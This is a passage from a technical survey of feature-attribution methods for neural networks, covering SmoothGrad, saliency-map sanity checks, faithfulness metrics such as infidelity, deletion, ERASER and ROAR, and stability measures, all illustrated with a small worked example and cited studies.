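∇fσ(x) = E[ z · f(x + z) ] / σ²

This is the formula for the coefficients of the linear model that best fits f's outputs on the noisy copies. So SmoothGrad measures how f responds on average to random changes of about size σ, in both directions and in all features at once. Removing x1 instead changes one feature in one direction. With σ = 2, the score is 0.32, which implies that moving x1 from 3 to 0 lowers the output by 0.95, but the true drop is 2.

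Smilkov and colleagues had a different reason for smoothing. Raw gradient maps of photographs look speckled, and the researchers considered two possible explanations: the network really relies on scattered pixels, or the slopes fluctuate sharply over tiny distances and the speckle is meaningless. They gradually changed one image by an amount too small to see. The network classified every image along the way correctly, yet the slopes for a single pixel changed a lot. This supports the second explanation, though they called it a conjecture. They compared methods on 200 images by eye, judging whether the highlights fell on the object, because they had no correct maps to compare with. Their experiments therefore show that SmoothGrad maps look cleaner, but not that they are more faithful.

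Noise can also push the copies outside the range of possible inputs. *AdaptGrad* (2024) identifies this as a separate source of error and finds it in almost every SmoothGrad map, with a share as high as 12.6%. In the small example with σ = 2, about 7% of the copies have a negative x1. If x1 can't be negative, as with age, these impossible inputs account for about two fifths of the score of 0.32.

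### Do the maps depend on what the network learned?

Clean-looking maps may depend little on what the network has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two tests of whether they do. In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and checked whether the maps changed. In the second, they shuffled the training labels, trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. A method whose maps stay the same can't help debug the network, because a broken network would get the same maps.

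Adebayo and colleagues ran the tests on photographs, handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. Plain gradients changed substantially in both tests, and so did SmoothGrad maps in the label test. Guided backpropagation failed because its maps stayed nearly the same however many layers were randomised. This method computes a gradient but discards negative values at each ReLU on the backward pass, which produces very sharp maps. Integrated gradients and gradient times input gave mixed results. The outline of a bird remained visible in their maps after several blocks of layers had lost their trained weights, but the pattern of positive and negative scores broke down almost immediately. Someone who looked only at the size of the scores could have mistaken a map from a randomised network for a real explanation.

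The maps that failed looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that finds sharp transitions in an image without a trained model. Adebayo and colleagues explain the resemblance using a network with one layer of identical small filters whose outputs are summed. The slope for a pixel depends only on which nearby units are switched on. Across a uniform patch of sky, the same units are on, so the slopes are the same. At an edge, the pattern of active units changes, and the slopes change with it. The network's structure therefore makes edges visible even if its weights are random.

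The plain gradient passes easily when a deep network's weights are randomized, because this alters the network's slopes almost everywhere. But it can still miss a change that matters. Suppose we change the x1 component of the small example from 2·min(x1, 1) to −5·min(x1, 1). The contribution of x1 at (3, 1) goes from 2 to −5, and integrated gradients reflect the change, but the gradient there is still (0, −2).

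Yona and Greenfeld (2021) later criticised the test itself in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They point out that an image of a handwritten digit contains nothing but the digit, so saliency maps for a random network and a trained one could both highlight it for good reason. They built tasks in which the relevant part of the image differs from what merely stands out. In one, each image joined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. With a trained network, both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso, but with an untrained network they highlighted both photographs. So guided backpropagation can be sensitive to what a network has learned, and its failure on the test depends partly on the task.

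*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber et al., 2022) found a deeper problem, which is that the scoring can reward noise. A common way to compare two maps is the structural similarity index (SSIM), which multiplies how similar two patches are in average brightness by how closely they vary together. Two maps of random noise don't vary together, so their similarity is near zero, which counts as an excellent result in these checks. Gradients of ReLU networks resemble noise, so they may score well for that reason alone.

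Binder and colleagues also argue that faithful maps should partly survive the randomisation. As long as the lower layers keep their trained weights, anything they filter out, such as the surface of a lake, cannot reach the layers above, whatever weights those layers have. When they occluded parts of images and compared the effects on the output with the maps, guided backpropagation did clearly better than the plain gradient, although it had ranked below the plain gradient in the sanity check.

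These objections undermine rankings based on the test more than its basic idea. If a map stays the same when every weight is random, it still can't reveal anything the network learned. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) supports part of the original result. It found that every method it tested that doesn't modify the backpropagated gradients is sensitive to random weights. Researchers now use the test more cautiously. *Playing the network backward* (2026) still runs it but deliberately leaves out SSIM, and *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) treats it as a complementary diagnostic.

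Randomizing a network's weights is an extreme change, and people who debug networks usually care about subtler ones. *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs on three versions of the same photographs. A translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats in the first version, on half of each in the second, and on none in the third. The first network learned to use the watermark as a clue, and its AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 on test images in which the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs. A useful attribution method should give the watermark much more importance in this network than in the other two.

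For integrated gradients and four other methods, the importance of the watermark region depended much more on whether the test image contained a watermark (over 45% of the variation) than on whether the watermark had been informative in training (at most 3%). The study didn't include plain gradients or SmoothGrad. Clark and colleagues also dropped the signs of the scores. Adebayo and colleagues had seen integrated gradients change most in their signs, so signed maps might have done better. But people often use unsigned maps, and these would have led them to see a watermark problem in networks that didn't have one.

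### More smoothing makes maps more stable and less like the gradient

Smoothing has a clearer benefit for stability under retraining. Suppose the small model is retrained on other data and levels off at x1 = 1.2 instead of 1. At x1 = 1.1, the original model has a slope of 0 and the retrained model has a slope of 2, although their outputs are close, at 2 and 2.2. With σ = 1, SmoothGrad gives 0.92 for the original model and 1.08 for the retrained one. The formula that uses outputs in place of slopes shows why this works in general. If the outputs of two models never differ by more than d, their SmoothGrad maps can't differ by more than about 0.8·d/σ, however jagged the models are.

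Ye and Farnia (2025), in *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, prove a related result about training. They consider two training sets that differ in a single example and bound how far apart the resulting maps can be. Under assumptions about the smoothness of the training loss, the bound for SmoothGrad equals the bound for the plain gradient times a factor that shrinks towards zero as σ grows. They also bound the distance between the SmoothGrad map and the plain gradient of the same network:

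fidelity error ≤ Λ · σ · √m

where m is the number of input features and Λ depends on the size of the network's weights. Both results are upper limits. They suggest a trade-off but don't prove that the actual errors move this way.

Ye and Farnia split the training images of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, into two separate sets of 500,000, trained a network on each, and compared the networks' maps for the same test images. As σ increased, the two networks' maps became more similar to each other but less similar to their own unsmoothed versions. With σ at 15% of the pixel range, the overlap between the 500 highest-scoring pixels of the two gradient maps doubled from 0.061 to 0.122, or from about 57 shared pixels to 109. Most of the top pixels therefore still depended on which photographs the network was trained on. Smoothing also made maps more similar in most comparisons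 between different architectures, though for one pair it lowered the SSIM of integrated-gradients maps from 0.268 to 0.242.

"Fidelity" in this work means closeness to the plain gradient, which can conflict with faithfulness to the model. In the small example, raising σ from 1 to 2 moves the SmoothGrad map further from the gradient but also makes the importance of x1 visible. Ye and Farnia recommend little smoothing for debugging a particular network's mistake and more for learning about the world from networks in general, where a result should not depend on one training run. That seems right, but a stable map can still be wrong about the question someone is asking. Heavy smoothing never gives x1 its contribution of 2, however often the small model is retrained, except by coincidence when the map is multiplied by the input and σ is chosen to fit.

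### When is a gradient a good guide?

For a change d in the input, the gradient predicts that the output will change by ∇f(x)·d. If f curves smoothly and its curvature is at most M, the prediction is off by at most

½ · M · |d|²

The x2 component of the small example has a curvature of 2. According to the gradient, lowering x2 from 1 to 0.9 should raise the output by 0.2, but the true rise is 0.19. Lowering x2 from 1 to 0 should raise the output by 2, but the true rise is 1. The change is ten times as large, and the error grows a hundredfold, from 0.01 to 1. For x1, the gradient is exact for any decrease of up to 2, where x1 reaches the corner, and wrong beyond that.

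A gradient is therefore a good guide when the model is nearly linear over the change that the user cares about. It is well suited to finding which pixels an attacker could alter imperceptibly to change the classification. It is much less suitable for asking whether a bank would still have rejected an applicant with large debts if the applicant had none. Anyone who can run the model can check the linear approximation by making the change, running the model again, and comparing the result with the gradient's prediction.

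The plain gradient does well in one genetics benchmark. *Benchmarking interpretability of deep learning for predictive genomics* (Reynolds and Pan, 2025) trained networks to predict height from more than half a million genetic variants, using about 300,000 participants in the UK Biobank, a large health database. Each variant is coded as 0, 1 or 2, the number of copies of the rarer form a person carries. Reynolds and Pan planted 400 artificial variants with known effects of four types and counted how many each attribution method ranked in the top 1%. They also added shuffled decoy variants to estimate how many real variants ranked near the top by chance, and trained ten networks to see how much the scores varied.

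On average, SmoothGrad raised the share of planted variants found by about 0.16 and precision (the estimated share of top-ranked real variants with a true association) by about 0.06. Almost all of these gains came from the three methods that use a baseline: integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and Gradient SHAP. For dominant variants, where one copy has the same effect as two, smoothing raised the share found by integrated gradients from 39% to 99%. Gradient saliency already found 99% without smoothing. Its precision was 0.92 with or without SmoothGrad, and its scores varied slightly more between networks with smoothing (a median relative deviation of 0.41) than without (0.38). Reynolds and Pan gave unsmoothed gradient saliency the highest combined score overall.

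The pattern may arise because the baseline was the most common genotype. Baseline methods multiply by the difference from the baseline, so anyone with the common genotype gets a score of zero for that variant. Adding noise makes these scores non-zero and reflective of the slope, so the baseline methods behave more like the plain gradient. All methods found every planted variant with an additive effect, in which each copy adds the same amount. They found only about a fifth of the variants that acted in interacting pairs, and smoothing barely helped. Some of the missed variants may be ones the network never learned to use, which an attribution method shouldn't highlight.

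### Training a network to have better gradients

Since gradients mislead when a model bends sharply, an alternative to repairing the maps is to train a model that bends less. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, start from a network with a single unit, f(x) = H(w·x), where H is the activation function. If the input moves from x to x̃, the gradient changes by at most

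(largest curvature of H) · ‖w‖² · ‖x̃ − x‖

So flatter activation functions and smaller weights give more stable explanations. The derivation doesn't cover deep networks, but it motivated two changes to their training.

One is adversarial training, which finds the small change to each training image that most increases the error, then trains the network on the altered image. The other is a smoothing block that takes the grids of numbers produced by an early layer, blurs each with a Gaussian filter, combines the blurred grids using learned weights, and adds the result to the originals. They compared ordinary training, adversarial training, and adversarial training with the smoothing block on each of three image collections.

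Adversarial training made gradient maps sparser, with most of the importance concentrated in fewer pixels. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, sparsity rose from 0.49 to 0.68 on a scale from 0 to 1, and was 0.67 with the smoothing block. The maps also changed less when Bhusal and colleagues added noise to the input, and the smoothing block reduced the change further.

The results were different for a measure of stability that compares the change in the map with the change in the network's output. By this measure, adversarial training reduced stability on all three datasets, and the smoothing block recovered only part of what was lost. In the main results, stability with the smoothing block was still worse than with ordinary training for all six combinations of dataset and attribution method, although a second set of results in the same paper shows one combination as slightly better.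 The claim that smoothing "restores" stability is therefore true mainly in comparison with adversarial training alone.

The faithfulness score measures how much accuracy falls when the highest-scoring pixels are removed. Compared with ordinary training, the full method raised the score for plain gradients from 0.20 to 0.24 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.13 to 0.19 on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. For integrated gradients on pictures of clothing, it lowered the score from 0.32 to 0.28. The scores come from different networks, so a higher score might mean that the map is more faithful or that the network copes less well with missing pixels.

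The full method made the classifier's explanations clearer and the classifier harder to fool with small alterations, but it also made the classifier considerably less accurate. Accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test images fell from 90.9% with ordinary training to 80.8%, and on ImageNette it fell from 96.3% to 66.6%.

Bhusal and colleagues also showed gradient maps to 65 graduate students with at least a year's experience in computer vision. Each student rated 60 maps from 1 to 5 without knowing which network had produced them. The average rating for whether a map gave enough information to understand the decision was 2.08 with ordinary training, 2.99 with adversarial training and 3.33 with the smoothing block. For trust in the classification, the averages were 2.02, 3.08 and 3.14. When the students saw the three maps side by side, 58% chose the one from the network with the smoothing block as the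 easiest to understand. Students praised these maps for matching the object better, but edge detectors also produce maps that match objects. The students didn't have to predict what the networks would do with a changed image, so we can't tell from the ratings whether they understood the networks better.

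## How is faithfulness measured, and why do the measures disagree?

Most measures of faithfulness change an input and compare the model's response with what the explanation implied. Researchers need such tests because attribution methods often contradict each other. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. But the same explanation can also rank first by one measure and last by another, mostly because each measure tests the attribution scores as a different claim about the model.

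In the formulas below, φ is the list of scores and S is a set of features. "f(x without S)" is the output when the features in S take their baseline values, and "f(only S)" is the output when all the other features do.

### Predicting the size of a change

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, treat each score as a rate, so a score of 2 means that lowering the feature by 1 should lower the output by 2. If I is the list of amounts by which a test lowers the features, then

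infidelity = E[ ( I·φ − (f(x) − f(x − I)) )² ]

Here I·φ is the predicted fall in the output, f(x) − f(x − I) is the true fall, and E is the average over the changes the tester chooses. A perfect explanation scores zero.

In the example f(x1, x2) = 2·min(x1, 1) − x2², the gradient at (3, 1) is (0, −2), which gives local rates of change. The contributions (2, −1) are the total changes in f as each feature moves from its baseline. Dividing them by the distances moved, 3 and 1, gives the average rates (2/3, −1).

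| Change | True fall in output | Fall predicted by the gradient | Fall predicted by the contributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 from 3 to 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| x2 from 1 to 0 | −1 | −2 | −1 |
| x2 from 1 to 0.9 | −0.19 | −0.20 | −0.10 |

If the test removes whole features, the gradient has squared errors of 4 and 1, so its infidelity is 2.5, while the contributions have no error. If the test instead lowers x2 by 0.1, the gradient does better, with a squared error of 0.0001 against 0.0081 for the contributions. The gradient is closer than the contributions for any decrease of less than 0.5 in x2, and for any decrease of less than 2.4 in x1. The additive model's curves would give the right answer in every row, which a list with one number per feature can't do.

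Yeh and colleagues prove general versions of this. If the test changes one feature at a time by a vanishingly small amount, the explanation with the lowest infidelity is the gradient. If the test sets one feature at a time to zero, the best explanation gives each feature the resulting fall in the model's output divided by the feature's original value. With a particular weighting over groups of features, the best explanation corresponds to the Shapley values, which average each feature's effect over every order in which the features could be added. An infidelity score therefore depends partly on whether the test makes the same changes that the explanation was designed for.

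A test that mixes small and large changes still favors the large ones, because squaring the errors gives them most of the weight. If the test lowers x2 by 0.1 half the time and by 1 the other half, the best single rate is −1.01, almost the same as the contribution's −1. The score also depends on units. Entering the raw contributions (2, −1) as if they were rates would predict a fall of 6 when x1 goes to zero and give an infidelity of 8, worse than the gradient's. Yeh and colleagues advise comparing rates and totals separately.

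Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, use a more forgiving test:

faithfulness correlation = Corr( sum of φ over S, f(x) − f(x without S) )

The correlation is computed over random sets S of a fixed size, and it tests only whether sets with higher total scores cause larger falls. Multiplying every score by ten, or adding the same number to every score, leaves the result unchanged. In the small example with one feature removed at a time, the contributions and the gradient both get a correlation of 1, because both give x1 a higher score than x2. Two features are too few for a serious test, since the correlation can only be 1 or −1. Even with many features, this measure can't establish that a feature with a score of zero has no effect.

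### Removing the highest-scoring features

Another group of measures starts with the features that the explanation ranks highest. *RISE* (2018), a paper on explaining image classifiers, introduced two curves for this purpose. For the deletion curve, a program removes pixels in order of importance and records the probability of the class after each step. For the insertion curve, it starts from an image with little or no information and restores the pixels in the same order. The scores are the areas under the curves, which are roughly

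deletion = average over k of f(x without the top k features)

insertion = average over k of f(only the top k features)

Lower deletion scores and higher insertion scores are better. Both scores depend only on the order in which an explanation ranks the features. In the small example, deleting x1 first gives outputs of 1, −1 and 0, which average 0, while deleting x2 first gives 1, 2 and 0, which average 1. The contributions rank x1 first, and so does the gradient, because its value for x1 (0) is greater than its value for x2 (−2). The two explanations therefore get the same deletion score, although the gradient gives x1 no importance. If the tester ranks features by absolute value instead, the gradient puts x2 first and gets the worse score of 1.

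For text, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets, evaluate rationales, which are sets of words that supposedly support a prediction. With f as the probability of the predicted class and R as the rationale,

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without R)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(only R)

High comprehensiveness is evidence that the model needed the selected words, while low sufficiency (lower is better) is evidence that those words alone would have been enough. When an explanation scores words instead of selecting a set, DeYoung and colleagues take the highest-scoring words, either as many as human annotators marked on average or the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% in turn.

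Even in their original results, the two measures, comprehensiveness and sufficiency, ranked some methods differently. On film reviews, rationales from gradients were more comprehensive than rationales from attention weights (0.142 against 0.129) but less sufficient (0.112 against 0.097, where lower is better). LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's outputs on altered inputs, did better than either on both measures, scoring 0.187 for comprehensiveness and 0.093 for sufficiency.

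Interactions between features can cause this sort of disagreement. Suppose a classifier calls a review positive if it contains "superb" or "moving", and a review contains both. The word "superb" is sufficient for the prediction, but removing it doesn't change the prediction. If the classifier instead requires both words, removing "superb" changes the prediction, but "superb" alone isn't sufficient. An additive model can't produce this conflict on the logit scale. If the contributions of the features in a rationale R add up to C, removing R lowers the logit by C, and keeping only R leaves the logit C above its baseline. A rationale with a larger C is therefore better by both measures, and the same reasoning applies to deletion and insertion.

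Three faithfulness measures can each give the best score to a different explanation of the same black box. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) construct a function of four features that outputs 20 when all are present. Removing a single feature lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 or 1, depending on the feature.

| Scores for features 1 to 4 | Top two features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
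|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

The scores in the top row exactly match the effect of removing one feature at a time. But features 3 and 4 are largely redundant. Removing either one lowers the model's output by at most 2, while removing both lowers it by 19. The explanation that ranks them highest therefore has the best comprehensiveness, even though its scores are the least accurate for single removals.

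With images, the scores also depend on the shape of the map. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) points out that deletion gives better scores to maps that pick out a few regions sharply, because the probability then drops fast. Insertion gives better scores to more spread-out maps, which restore secondary information sooner. The paper favours deletion because its early steps stay close to the real image, whereas insertion starts from an all-black one.

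### Inputs the model has never seen

All these removal tests are valid only if the model's response shows what the missing feature contributed. But a photograph full of grey squares is out-of-distribution, or unlike anything in the model's training data, and the model may respond to the squares themselves.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large this effect can be. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. The accuracy of a network trained on ordinary photographs fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but networks trained from scratch on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels still held most of the information, so the drop came mostly from the unfamiliar look of the images.

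Their remedy, ROAR ("remove and retrain"), works as follows. A program scores every pixel of every training and test image, replaces the highest-scoring share t with the average colour, trains a new network on the altered images, and measures

ROAR accuracy at t = test accuracy of the network trained without the top t of pixels

Lower accuracy after removing the top-ranked pixels and retraining is better, and the baseline is a random choice of pixels. Hooker and colleagues trained five networks for each setting. Gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than random. SmoothGrad did worse than the single maps it averages, but two of its variants did far better than random. One averages the squares of the noisy gradients, and the other takes their variance.

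ROAR tests whether the high-scoring pixels carry information about the label that a new network can't find elsewhere, so this result doesn't prove that SmoothGrad misdescribes the original network. If two features are copies of each other and the original network uses only one, a correct explanation ranks that one first, but removing it doesn't lower the new network's accuracy. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained model is a different model and that redundant features can hide importance. They respond by removing several shares of the pixels, since accuracy should drop sharply once the last copy is gone. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also found a persistent bias towards blurry maps in both ROAR and ROAD, a later test that replaces the removed pixels with more natural-looking values.

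If the network isn't retrained, the choice of what replaces the removed parts of an input can decide whether a method looks useful at all. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, tested seven saliency methods on a network that sorts breast MRI scans into no lesion, benign and malignant with 57% accuracy. They removed patches from 116 test scans in four ways: painting them black, painting them white, filling them with the scan's own lowest intensity, and attention masking, in which the network leaves the patch out of its computation. The black and white values were outside the range of the scans. The table gives deletion scores for three gradient-based methods and for patches removed in random order.

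| Deletion score (lower is better) | Black | White | Lowest intensity | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |

With black patches, every method is within 0.01 of random order, and HiResCAM is slightly worse than random. With attention masking, HiResCAM beats random order by almost 0.1, and Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout beat it by 0.18. Poolpol and colleagues write that methods perform much like random masking under fixed-intensity replacement, but in their results this holds mainly for black. Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout also swap ranks depending on the filling, but their confidence intervals overlap so much that this could be chance. The same is true of the ranking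 changes between deletion and insertion, and of those that appear when only the first 30% of patches count. There is much stronger evidence that the filling changes how far the methods differ from random order.

Guide Labs, a company that trains language models with built-in explanations, combines the two problems in one definition. As noted earlier, the definition in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* depends on a stated family of interventions and a tolerance ξ. It has two conditions:

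- **Agreement.** |predicted change in output − true change| ≤ ξ.
- **Validity.** Training prepared the model for these interventions, either by including inputs of this kind or by explicitly regularising the model's behaviour on them.

In the small example with a tolerance of 0.05, the gradient satisfies agreement when x2 decreases by 0.1 (an error of 0.01) but not when x2 is removed (an error of 1). The contribution rates fail for the decrease (an error of 0.09) and satisfy agreement for the removal (an error of 0). Guide Labs uses the conditions to classify the failures of post-hoc methods. Gradients tend to break agreement when the change is large, while methods that replace words or pixels with arbitrary values break validity. Guide Labs trains its own language model to restore randomly masked words, so an input with a masked word resembles the model's training inputs. A change to a concept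 inside the model is valid if it keeps the concept at values that occur in practice.

Measures can still disagree when the validity condition is met. Suppose the small model had the extra term x1·x2 and its training had included inputs with missing features. At (3, 1), removing x1 alone would lower the output by 5 and removing x2 alone would lower it by 2, but removing both would lower it by 4, not by the sum of 7. Scores based on single removals would be exact for removing either feature alone but wrong for removing both. The family of interventions therefore has to specify how many features may change together.

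### Comparing with a known answer

Researchers can avoid removal altogether if they know in advance which features matter, as with the planted genetic variants discussed earlier. They can then compute, for example,

precision at k = (number of planted features among the top k) / k

Researchers can use synthetic data to test whether an explanation names the features the model uses. They know which features they built into the data, but usually have to assume that the model learned to use the same ones. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, make this objection to any comparison with outside annotations. If a network has learned a shortcut, a faithful explanation should show the shortcut and would score lower for doing so. Oh and Jin add that even a perfectly faithful explanation of a perfectly accurate model doesn't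 establish that the world works the way the model does.

Human annotations are an even worse measure of faithfulness, because they record what people find relevant, which may differ from what the model used. On the film reviews in ERASER, attention weights matched the words people had marked better than LIME did (0.417 against 0.280, where 1 is perfect), but LIME scored better on both comprehensiveness and sufficiency.

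A similar confusion can affect tests in which an evaluator uses an explanation to predict what the model will do. Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, used a language model as the evaluator and warned that, on familiar datasets, such an evaluator can often guess the model's decision from general knowledge of the task. They therefore trained three players of a survival game to have different goals, such as hoarding items or avoiding fights, and checked predictions by running the player in edited situations. When a language model with access to ordinary attribution tools wrote the explanations, they led to correct predictions less than 20% of the time. The share rose to 46% when the system first tested each claim in its draft against the player. Fluency was close to perfect in both cases, so it did not indicate how faithful the explanations were.

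### Choosing a measure for a purpose

Shanklin and colleagues argue that much of this disagreement isn't measurement error. They rewrite eight measures in a common form with three parts: a set of comparison inputs, a rule for assessing the model's output on each one, and a way to aggregate the assessments. Infidelity uses the chosen changes I as its comparisons, assesses each by the squared gap between the predicted and true falls in output, and takes the mean. Faithfulness correlation uses random sets of features, records each set's total score and the fall in output, and computes the correlation between the two. Comprehensiveness needs only one comparison. ROAR doesn't fit this form because it changes the model as well as the input.

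In their view, all eight measures test whether an explanation's claim about the model is accurate, but a list of feature scores doesn't specify that claim. It could be a set of predictions, a ranking, or a selection of features that the model needs or that would suffice. More careful measurement can't settle which is meant, so someone has to choose and justify the choice by the explanation's purpose.

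Shanklin and colleagues' main case is the notice that American lenders must send when they refuse credit. The notice has to state the "principal reasons", and the official interpretation requires these to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed a way to pick the reasons when a complex model makes the decision. They group related features into factors and choose an approved reference profile. They then switch the factors from the reference's values to the applicant's, one at a time, and average each factor's effect on the log-odds of default over every possible order. The notice names the factors with the largest averages. Shanklin and colleagues show that this is equivalent to choosing the notice that scores highest on a version of faithfulness correlation.

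They then ask which parts of that measure the law and its purposes support. The reference profile corresponds to the baseline. The notice should tell applicants where they fell short of approval, and one of the regulator's examples compares them with people at or slightly above the passing score, so a profile near the approval threshold seems right. The bank's procedure allows this, but its illustration uses a much stronger applicant, at the favourable 75th percentile on every feature.

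Interactions are harder to attribute to individual features. Suppose a short credit history and high use of available credit raise an applicant's log-odds of default by 4, but only when they occur together, while late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Averaging over the orders in which features can be added assigns 2 each to credit history and credit use, so a notice listing the two largest contributions would list late payments and inquiries. But correcting either credit history or credit use would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting late payments or inquiries would. If the lender's record of credit use were wrong, nothing in the notice would prompt the applicant to check it.

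Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would solve this problem but create another. If either of two factors is enough to trigger a penalty and the applicant has both, correcting only one changes nothing, so neither would appear in the notice. Shanklin and colleagues leave the choice open, but conclude that anyone who uses the averaging method has to explain why dividing joint effects among factors should matter more than pointing applicants to the most useful correction. For an additive model without interaction terms, both methods give the same ranking, and one only has to choose the reference profile.

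### Are the measures too unreliable to use?

Others doubt that choosing carefully is enough. *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI* (Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover, 2024) tested four measures on decision trees, which reach each output through a series of yes-or-no questions about single pixels. For each image, the explanation listed the pixels the tree had used. A good measure should give such an explanation a perfect score, but none of the four did.

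| Measure | Perfect score, according to the study | Plain black background | Textured background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 1 | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| The same, removing one region at a time | 1 | 0.78 | 0.49 |
| Average fall as top regions change | 1 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Infidelity | 0 | 6.0 | 86 million |

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues conclude that current measures "are not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios". They add that two earlier studies, which tested measures against general requirements instead of known explanations, also found the measures inadequate.

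The experiment doesn't fully support this conclusion. The list of consulted pixels is certainly right, but the pixels' scores came from the impurity criterion, which trees use in training to choose their questions. These scores needn't match how far the output moves when a pixel changes, which is what infidelity and the correlations test. There is also no reason to expect a correct ranking to produce an average fall of exactly 1, since the size of the fall depends on the model's outputs. Shanklin and colleagues would say that the study attributed one claim to the explanation and tested others.

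The difference between the two backgrounds is harder to explain away. The researchers produced the explanations the same way both times, and three of the four scores got much worse when blacked-out regions no longer blended into the background. The trees were different too, so the background may not be the only cause, but the pattern fits the collapse that Hooker and colleagues saw without retraining. Rejecting all such measures still seems too strong, because a test can be informative if the scores are meant to predict a stated change and the model has been trained on inputs changed in that way. The case for rejection is more convincing when researchers rank heatmaps by a single number without saying what the scores are supposed to predict, which is common.

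## How is stability measured, and against which changes?

A lender that explains its refusals may need its explanations to stay similar both when an applicant reapplies with a slightly higher income (input stability) and when the lender retrains its model on newer data (retraining stability).

Input stability matters most when inputs vary slightly from one measurement to the next, as blood pressure readings do. Retraining stability matters most to people who want to learn about the world from a model. Someone debugging one model's mistake on one input may not need either kind of stability.

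Most research concerns input stability. *A Survey of Explainable AI in Deep Visual Modeling* (2023) notes that papers use different names for the same idea. Common alternatives are "robustness" and "sensitivity".

### Change in the explanation per unit of change in the input

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, measure input stability with a local Lipschitz estimate. If φ(x) is the list of scores at input x, the estimate is

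L(x) = largest value of ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖ over all x′ within a distance r of x

where ‖·‖ is the length of a list of numbers. A lower value means a more stable explanation. The restriction to nearby inputs is deliberate, since nobody expects two very different applicants to get the same explanation.

The model f(x1, x2) = 2·min(x1, 1) − x2² has a corner at x1 = 1, so it is a good test of the formula. The table compares the scores just below and just above x1 = 1, with x2 fixed.

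| Score for x1 | At x1 = 0.99 | At x1 = 1.01 | Change per unit of input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | 2 | 0 | 100 |
| Contribution | 1.98 | 2 | 1 |
| SmoothGrad, σ = 1 | 1.008 | 0.992 | 0.8 |

SmoothGrad is the most stable of the three, but its score of about 1 is a slope that the x1 curve doesn't have anywhere.

These ratios are for one pair of inputs, and the estimate takes the worst pair. Starting from 0.99, the worst neighbour for the gradient is just past the corner, where the ratio is almost 200. For the contribution it is any point below 0.99, where the ratio is 2, the slope of the curve. Moving the starting point closer to the corner raises the gradient's ratio without limit. Yeh and colleagues therefore prefer maximum sensitivity, which leaves out the division:

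maximum sensitivity = largest value of ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ over all x′ within a distance r of x

With r = 0.02 and x1 = 0.99, this measure is 2 for the gradient, 0.04 for the contribution and about 0.016 for SmoothGrad. It stays finite as long as the scores do, and sampling random neighbours gives a usable estimate.

Neither measure can fairly compare methods whose scores have different units. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's estimate has units when the scores are gradients or contributions, although they call it unitless. Recording x1 in hundredths changes the two inputs to 99 and 101. The gradient then falls from 0.02 to 0 and the contribution rises from 1.98 to 2, both over a distance of 2. Both ratios are now 0.01, so the hundredfold difference between the methods disappears.

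Finding the worst neighbour is also hard when the explanation is slow to compute. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola used an optimiser that chose each new neighbour based on the previous ones. They allowed it 200 attempts per input for most methods but only 40 for LIME and for SHAP, which estimates Shapley values. Tiny changes make no sense for categorical features, such as the type of charge in the COMPAS data, so they took those neighbours from the dataset.

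Every method tested on handwritten digits showed instability, LIME most of all. In general, methods that query the model on altered inputs were less stable than gradient methods. LIME and SHAP had a smaller search budget, but that could only have made them look more stable, so it doesn't explain this result. Gradient saliency was also unstable on a photograph of a bull mastiff. The optimiser found a nearly indistinguishable version that changed the network's probability only from 0.7308 to 0.7307, yet the two saliency maps were very different.

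### Stability and faithfulness

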